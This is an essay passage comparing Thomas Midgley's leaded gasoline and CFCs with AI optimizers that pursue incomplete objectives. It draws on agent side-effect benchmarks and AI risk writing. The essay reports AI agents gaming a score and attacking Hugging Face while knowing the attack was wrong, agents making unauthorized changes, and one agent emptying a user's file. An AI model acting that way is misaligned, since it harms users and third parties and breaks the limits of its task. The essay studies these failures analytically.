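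The agents damaged Hugging Face as a side effect of trying to cheat the score, which did not account for what happened to other companies. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The evidence about the agents' motive comes mostly from their messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drove them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that this did not affect anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

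### Finishing the job and doing damage

To study side effects separately from cheating, researchers need tasks that an agent can complete honestly, with a separate check for damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a test, with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies the result the user wanted and the changes the user had authorized. An agent that replied to a customer as requested but also added a comment to an internal ticket would complete the task and still fail the check for unauthorized changes.

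Eleven language models each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2 percent of the runs and made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorized change.

That last figure makes side effects look more common than they were. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant, so there was no goal to check, and the scoring rule counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. Counting these tasks separately is more accurate. The numbers of clear tasks in which the agent met or missed the goal, and the rate of side effects when it missed, are calculated from the published percentages.

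| Type of run | Number of runs | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 495 | 38.8% |
| Clear request, goal met | About 1,480 | 4.1% |
| Clear request, goal missed | About 240 | About 35% |

For clear requests, about one in 25 successes had an unscored side effect. Unauthorized changes were much more common when the agent failed, perhaps often because the same mistake caused both. Replying to the wrong email, for example, misses the goal and also sends a message nobody asked for. Such errors can happen without an optimizer sacrificing one thing for another. The test also measures only whether the user had authorized a change, so some of the extra changes may have been harmless.

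*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which damage was much more likely. The researchers had a language model make small changes to the instructions for ordinary programming tasks, for up to five attempts, until an agent completed the task and also caused a specific kind of harm. The new instructions were not supposed to request or mention the harm. This produced 1,046 tasks, and the researchers kept the 150 that other language models rated highest for quality.

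In one of them, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if it runs twice. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the source file. The combined file was correct, but the user had lost the original. Emptying the file helped the agent complete the task, as in Russell's account of neglected variables. Commenting on a ticket after answering a customer's email doesn't improve the answer, so optimization pressure is a weaker explanation for that kind of side effect.

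Chen and colleagues also tested four newer models that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average, these completed 95.1 percent of the tasks, but only 37.0 percent without causing the harm. The share of tasks that a model completed while causing the harm ranged from 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are a poor guide to everyday programming, because the researchers deliberately selected tasks on which an agent had already done damage. But the harm was not just a weakness of older models, since all four models were stronger than any the researchers had used to find the tasks.

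More capable agents will not necessarily cause fewer side effects, but an agent can have a high success rate without causing many. In the office test, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal almost equally often, in 88.1 and 87.6 percent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent. The difference probably comes from how their developers built or trained them. A broader training objective is one possible cause, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle it. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one rewarded only for finishing the task and the other also penalized for unauthorized changes, and then give both tasks where they could cause kinds of damage the penalty had not covered.

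## How far the comparison between the chemists and AI optimizers holds

The comparison between Midgley's inventions and AI optimizers fits some parts of the history much better than others, and it often fits lead and CFCs differently. An AI agent that empties a user's file to prevent duplicate lines completes its task but destroys something the task did not mention. Midgley's inventions look like the same mistake on a planetary scale, which is why people who write about dangerous technology often discuss them.

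### Who has made the comparison

Midgley's story is a standard cautionary tale about technology in general. *Bibliography of Articles on Thomas Midgley Consulted*, a personal reading list, includes "The Inventor Who Almost Ended the World", a November 2022 episode of Tim Harford's podcast *Cautionary Tales*. It also includes Vaclav Smil's book *Invention and Innovation* (2023), which covers leaded gasoline and CFCs in a chapter on inventions that people welcomed and later regretted.

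Johnson (2023), in *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes*, calls the danger of leaded gasoline to the public a "known unknown", a question people knew they had not answered, and the danger of CFCs an "unknown unknown", a question nobody had thought to ask. He expects future disasters to come from inventors like Midgley who are only trying to meet a consumer need, and gives gene editing and nanotechnology as examples. Later that month, Valley News' *Be careful what you wish for* (2023), a newspaper column about his article, added people who explore the limits of AI to this group.

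Andrew Miller's *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (October 2024) uses three industrial chemicals to describe three kinds of AI danger. Mustard gas does harm whenever somebody releases it, and dynamite is both a tool and a weapon. Leaded gasoline stands for systems that solve "narrowly-construed problems while causing broader ones". One of his examples is a program Amazon tried for screening job applicants, which learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked women down. Miller credits John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, with an earlier comparison of AI failures to leaded gasoline and other technologies.

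Midgley also appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, lists him with other scientists who persuaded themselves that something dangerous was safe and were harmed by it.

Most of these writers compare Midgley to the people who build AI. He can also be compared to the AI system itself, since Kettering gave him an objective and he searched for whatever satisfied it. Evidence that Midgley ignored warnings is relevant to the comparison with developers, while evidence about what his search measured is relevant to the comparison with optimizers.

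### The argument, step by step

None of these writers sets out the argument about optimizers in premises. A reconstruction could go like this:

1. The chemists were competent.
2. Their searches left out properties that mattered.
3. The harm came through those properties.
4. Skill at the scored task did not bring the omissions to light.
5. AI systems can also become very good at pursuing objectives that leave out things people care about.

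Therefore, a competent AI system could cause a catastrophe without intending one.

The first four premises are historical, so they can be checked separately for each chemical.

| Premise | Tetraethyl lead | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | True of the search for an antiknock agent, doubtful for public health | True, including the tests for poisoning and fire |
| Omitted properties | Lead in the exhaust, from a metal that doctors knew was poisonous | Lifetime in the open air and effect on ozone |
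| Harm through the omission | True | True, though spray cans made it much larger |
| Skill did not reveal the omission | True, but outsiders pointed it out before the first sale | True for about 40 years |

Competence here has to mean skill at the assigned task. Midgley's group found an additive about 50 times as strong as aniline, and later a gas that met a difficult specification. The group was less competent in a wider sense, since there is no sign that Midgley estimated how much lead would reach the streets. A more broadly competent system might make that estimate, so the premise is weakest for the kind of AI that worries people most.

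The refrigerant specification was also not especially narrow. It covered toxicity, flammability, stability and cost, and the developers asked for outside tests before they sold the gas. R-12 is therefore a better warning than TEL against relying on a longer list of requirements.

The harm from CFCs also depended on a use that the specification did not cover. According to Johnson, two chemists at the US Department of Agriculture invented a device in 1941 that used R-12 to spray insecticide as a fine mist. Malaria contributed to the fall of the Philippines the next year, and the American military began producing "bug bombs" in large numbers to protect its troops. The aerosol industry that grew out of this used the gas in products such as hair spray. A refrigerator is supposed to keep its gas in, while a spray can releases all of it. Johnson considers the use in aerosols more dangerous to the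 environment than the use in refrigerators.

Leaded gasoline was a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but CFCs were closer to a near miss. Johnson cites an estimate that the phase-out of leaded gasoline saves 1.2 million lives a year. With CFCs, Popular Science's *Thomas Midgley, Jr. may have been the most environmentally disastrous person* points out that people recognized the problem before it could kill on a massive scale. The worst figures for CFCs describe what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In one simulation that Johnson describes, nearly two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065, and five minutes of sun in Washington or Paris would have been enough to cause sunburn.

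Such forecasts vary widely with the assumed growth in production and the chemistry in the model. Johnson also reports a National Academy of Sciences estimate that continued production at the same rate would destroy half the ozone layer by 2050, but the academy's 1982 estimate for constant production put the loss below 10 percent. Refrigeration saved lives by preserving food and vaccines, and Johnson thinks CFCs probably did more good than harm over the first few decades but threatened humanity over a century.

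The fourth premise is easy to accept for both chemicals, since neither the knock tests nor the guinea pig tests measured what went wrong. Atmospheric science was not advanced enough to help with CFCs either. G. M. B. Dobson made the first large-scale measurements of the ozone layer from the ground in 1926. Auguste Piccard and his assistant became the first people to reach the upper atmosphere when they rose to 52,000 feet by balloon in 1931, the year after Midgley announced his refrigerants.

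Johnson writes that in 1928 there was no real hint of a question worth asking. He is right about ozone, but the claim goes slightly too far, because the chemists could have asked how long the gas would last outdoors.

The fifth premise, which is about AI, rests on the mathematics of incomplete objectives and on experiments with molecule generators and computer agents, where the damage so far has been small. History can't establish this premise, but the chemists' searches show how large the damage can get when competent people who mean no harm leave something out of their objective. A clear example and a plausible mechanism provide much of the support needed for the report's conclusion, which is only that an AI system *could* do the same. Concluding that one probably *would* requires knowing how often such searches end badly.

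### Was lead a failure of measurement or of motive?

An obvious objection to the lead example is that people could see the danger without a better score. Experts wrote to Midgley about it in 1922, and more experts spoke in 1925 at what Needleman and Gee call the "one day trial" of leaded gasoline. Miller blames motivated reasoning. He says the developers wanted a lucrative market and persuaded themselves and everyone else to ignore the critics. Johnson describes a company that kept the profits and left the public to bear the costs. If Miller and Johnson are right, adding "must not poison people" to Midgley's list in 1921 might have changed little, because the companies would have argued that a few grams per gallon did not count as poisoning.

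The order of events suggests that the narrow score and the profit motive were both necessary. The score put TEL at the top of the list in 1921, and profit later gave the companies a reason to defend it. Without that score, the companies might have ended up defending a benzene blend, and they might have looked harder at the exhaust before selling anything if profit had not motivated them.

Miller oversimplifies the motive when he says General Motors suppressed ethanol, a harmless solution, because the company could not patent it. But General Motors held patents on alcohol blends. Supplying enough ethanol was also a real problem, although executives exaggerated it when they told the public that no alternative existed.

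Calling profit a proxy objective only partly answers the complaint. The company maximized its earnings, which did not include public health, so in that sense it behaved like an optimizer with a narrow reward. But almost any wrongdoing, including burglary, can be described as pursuing a narrow objective, and the description leaves out whether the person had been warned. Someone who has read the warnings and carries on is to blame in a way that someone who never had them is not. The remedies also differ, because better measurement helps people who don't know about the harm, but those who know and carry on need somebody with the authority to stop them.

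Lead is therefore stronger evidence about AI developers than about AI systems, but the comparison with developers is also imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that Midgley insisted his product was safe, whereas several heads of AI companies say openly that theirs might kill everyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Amodei's is a personal guess and the engineers' is a design standard. But his estimate suggests that people can acknowledge a danger and still go ahead, so getting developers to admit the risk will not be enough.

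### The people between the search and the harm

Many people besides Midgley helped put lead into the world's air. Directors approved the factories, oil companies signed the contracts, a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban, and drivers bought the fuel. Johnson makes the same point about both inventions, which could not have done damage on this scale without factories, filling stations, spray cans and the American military. By 1935, companies had sold eight million refrigerators containing Freon. If a board or a regulator could have stopped the process at any stage, it seems unfair to blame the search.

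This objection works well against AI that only makes suggestions. A program that designs molecules is in Midgley's position at the laboratory bench. Chemists still have to make the molecule, somebody has to test it, and a company has to decide to sell it. Johnson lists defenses built since the 1920s, including the Environmental Protection Agency, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 and randomized trials. He thinks these are reasonably good at catching another TEL, where people know what to test for, but much less helpful against another CFC.

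The objection is weaker against AI agents that act on their own. When about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, they used a method they had found, and no board had approved a plan to attack the company. People had to build a factory to make tetraethyl lead, which gave them a chance to review the chemists' result first. An agent with access to computers can carry out the strategy it finds before anyone reviews it.

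Software can also be scaled up faster than a chemical. Johnson contrasts Midgley's products, which somebody had to manufacture gallon by gallon, with technologies that copy themselves, such as engineered genes that spread through a mosquito population. An AI model can spread quickly without copying itself, because its owner can run thousands of copies as soon as enough computers are free. The slow growth of the chemical industry gave critics of TEL several years to object, but they still failed.

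### A short list and an early stop

Midgley was a weak optimizer by modern standards. His final antiknock series had 24 test compounds, and replacing methane's hydrogen atoms with chlorine and fluorine gives only 15 molecules, counting methane itself. He also stopped when he found something good. A General Motors attorney, quoted by Kovarik, recalled that Kettering had announced "this is the answer" for iodine, then for aniline, then for selenium. When TEL followed, Alfred Sloan, the company's president, assumed that something better would soon turn up. Kettering evidently would settle for the first additive that worked well enough to sell.

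The theorems about extreme optimization therefore don't describe Midgley's searches, because nobody was pushing knock to its lowest possible value while every other property got far worse. If the 24 compounds had been random draws from a bell curve, the strongest would have been about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If strength and hidden harm had a correlation of 0.5, that compound's expected harm would have been only about one standard deviation above average.

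The chemists weren't powerful optimizers, so a critic can say that they tell us little about optimizers that are. The more worrying reading is that a designer can't rely on modest optimization to keep people safe, since a short list and a willingness to stop early were enough to produce TEL. Each gallon of leaded gasoline did moderate harm, but the total was enormous because people bought so many gallons.

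The second reading is better supported, but it doesn't follow that a stronger search would have done proportionately more damage. In the correlation model, the winning compound's expected harm grows only slowly as the list of candidates gets longer. The greater danger from advanced AI comes from how much of the world it might control, and Midgley's searches offer no evidence about that because he controlled only the choice of molecule.

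### Knowing about a side effect

An advanced AI system will probably know far more about side effects than Midgley did. Its training data will include the history of leaded gasoline, and if somebody asks it to find a fuel additive, it may well mention the dangers of lead. One could therefore argue that the comparison fails because the system wouldn't share the chemists' ignorance.

A system can represent a side effect accurately and still give it no weight when it chooses what to do. The lead case is the best example. Midgley knew that the compound had made him and his men ill, and that nobody had tested the exhaust. This knowledge did not change the recipe, because success in his job depended on stopping engine knock. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognized that the attack was wrong and carried on.

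CFCs show what can happen when nobody knows about a harm. Tetraethyl lead is a poor example of that problem because people already knew lead was poisonous, but for the same reason it is a good example of how knowing about a harm may not prevent it.

If a system can predict a side effect, though, its designers can ask for the prediction and then change the objective, which nobody could have done for ozone in 1930. This works only if the system reports what it actually predicts. Rewarding a system only when its proposal is accepted encourages it to play down bad news, and Midgley had the same incentive in 1922. Training it to report harms accurately, and having someone else decide whether to go ahead, would avoid judging both jobs by the same score. The Bureau of Mines study of exhaust was meant to provide this separation, but the company ended up with a veto over the report.

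### Cases chosen because they went wrong

People remember Midgley because both of his famous products turned out badly. Miller openly chose his examples in the same way. He set out to find a dangerous technology from the great age of industrial chemistry, and he found three. Examples chosen for their harm can illustrate a danger well, but they don't help estimate how common it is.

Two disasters from one laboratory are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 50 widely sold new chemicals does worldwide harm. The chance that two products from the same inventor both do so is 1 in 2,500. But if 1,000 inventors each have two successful products, the chance that at least one inventor's products both do worldwide harm is about one in three. Historians would then write about that inventor and not the other 999. Midgley's two searches also had the same research chief and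 corporate backing, so they are not independent tests.

A better approach is to look at other industrial searches of the period. Three well-known ones scored quite different things.

| Search | What counted as success | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Ehrlich's laboratory, a drug for syphilis, 1909 | A large gap between the dose that cures an animal and the dose it can tolerate | An arsenic compound, sold as Salvarsan, that cured many patients but had serious side effects |
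| BASF, a catalyst for making ammonia, from 1909 | Activity, durability and low cost | An iron catalyst that made cheap fertilizer possible, and also explosives |
| Paul Müller at Geigy, an insecticide, 1939 | Killing insects on contact, with an effect that lasts | DDT, which helped to control malaria and typhus and built up in wildlife |

Ehrlich's search is the most instructive. He started from arsenic, which is about as unpromising as lead, but he judged each compound by its toxicity as well as its effectiveness. He did this more than ten years before tetraethyl lead was found, so nobody needed modern toxicology to think of ranking chemicals by benefit and harm together. His task was easier, though, because the person who took the drug was also the person it might poison, and the effects appeared quickly.

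BASF tested thousands of catalysts in its ammonia search, which was much larger than Midgley's and relied just as much on trial and error. Carl Bosch, who led the project, later told Kettering that his own men would never work that way. The properties that the search did not score mattered little because the catalyst stays inside the reactor. Fertilizer runoff does pollute rivers and coasts, but that harm comes from the success of the whole process and would have followed from any good catalyst.

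DDT is closer to R-12. Müller wanted an insecticide that kept working for a long time, so persistence counted in its favor, much as stability did for the refrigerant. Millions of people then released both chemicals outdoors.

Three famous examples are not a fair sample, but they do suggest that a narrow score is not enough by itself to cause worldwide harm. People also released TEL, R-12 and DDT into the open on a huge scale, and either the substance or its poisonous part lasted. An AI system's objective is likewise more worrying when the system's actions reach many people and can't easily be undone. To find out how often narrow searches end badly, somebody would have to list products without regard to their outcomes, such as every new chemical that a few large companies began selling between 1900 and 1940, and then count the failures. None of the writers who use Midgley as a warning has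 done this.

### Slow harms and second chances

Both chemicals did their damage over decades, which gave people time to discover it and stop using them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) says that engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that if AI can be made safe this way, people will probably survive, so most of the danger lies in situations where the process breaks down. Leaded gasoline and CFCs are reassuring in one respect, because the process eventually worked for both, though it was slow and expensive.

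The dates show that discovering the harm was not always the hard part.

| | Tetraethyl lead | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First warning of the danger to the public | 1922 | 1974 |
| First major national restriction in the United States | Proposed in 1972 | Aerosol ban in 1978 |
| Time between them | About 50 years | 4 years |
| End of the problem | Last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 | Antarctic ozone expected to recover around 2066 |

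People recognized the danger of leaded gasoline before that of chlorofluorocarbons, but took far longer to bring it under control. Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* finds that fifty years passed before scientific, legal or regulatory challenges had any influence. Part of the reason is that the early warnings about lead were predictions, while Molina and Rowland had a detailed mechanism and Lovelock's measurements to support theirs. The lead industry also paid for most of the research into whether its product was harmful.

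Warnings may not deserve much of the credit for the end of leaded gasoline. Technology and Society's *American Poison*, a review of a book about Alice Hamilton, attributes it to the catalytic converter, which lead would have ruined. The converter explains why new cars needed unleaded fuel, but the EPA also limited lead on health grounds and defended the rule in court. Still, one of the main causes was a technical problem in a different part of the car, and nobody can count on an AI system's side effects interfering with something its owners want to sell.

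The harm was also "reversible" only in the sense that governments could stop the emissions and avoid adding to it. They could not give back the years of schooling to children who had already absorbed the lead, and the lead in old roadside soil is still there.

AI could be worse if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would have to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, on the first try. Most failures of present-day agents leave people able to correct them. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but investigators could study it afterwards, and OpenAI could change its systems. People disagree about whether lessons from such failures will still apply to much more capable systems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is mostly under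 control and work carefully toward one that fully accepts correction. It is not very hopeful about this approach and says that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless.

The alternative to learning from failures is to work everything out beforehand, and *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues that people have a poor record at that. Small errors creep into a long chain of reasoning, and without experiments nothing corrects them. Johnson's article contains a good counterexample. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The scientists could not test this on a small scale, but they calculated that it was very unlikely, and later physicists with better knowledge and computers confirmed that it was impossible. However, Teller had asked the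 right question, and the physics needed to answer it was fairly well understood. Neither was true of CFCs in 1930, and it is hard to know which situation AI developers are in.

An AI catastrophe could also be gradual. *What failure looks like*, an essay on AI risk, describes one in which machine learning makes society better and better at getting whatever it can measure. That would be much closer to Midgley's history than a machine that seizes power overnight, but a slow pace would not guarantee a timely correction. The delay in lead's effects made correction harder, because nobody fell ill soon enough after filling a tank to blame the gasoline.
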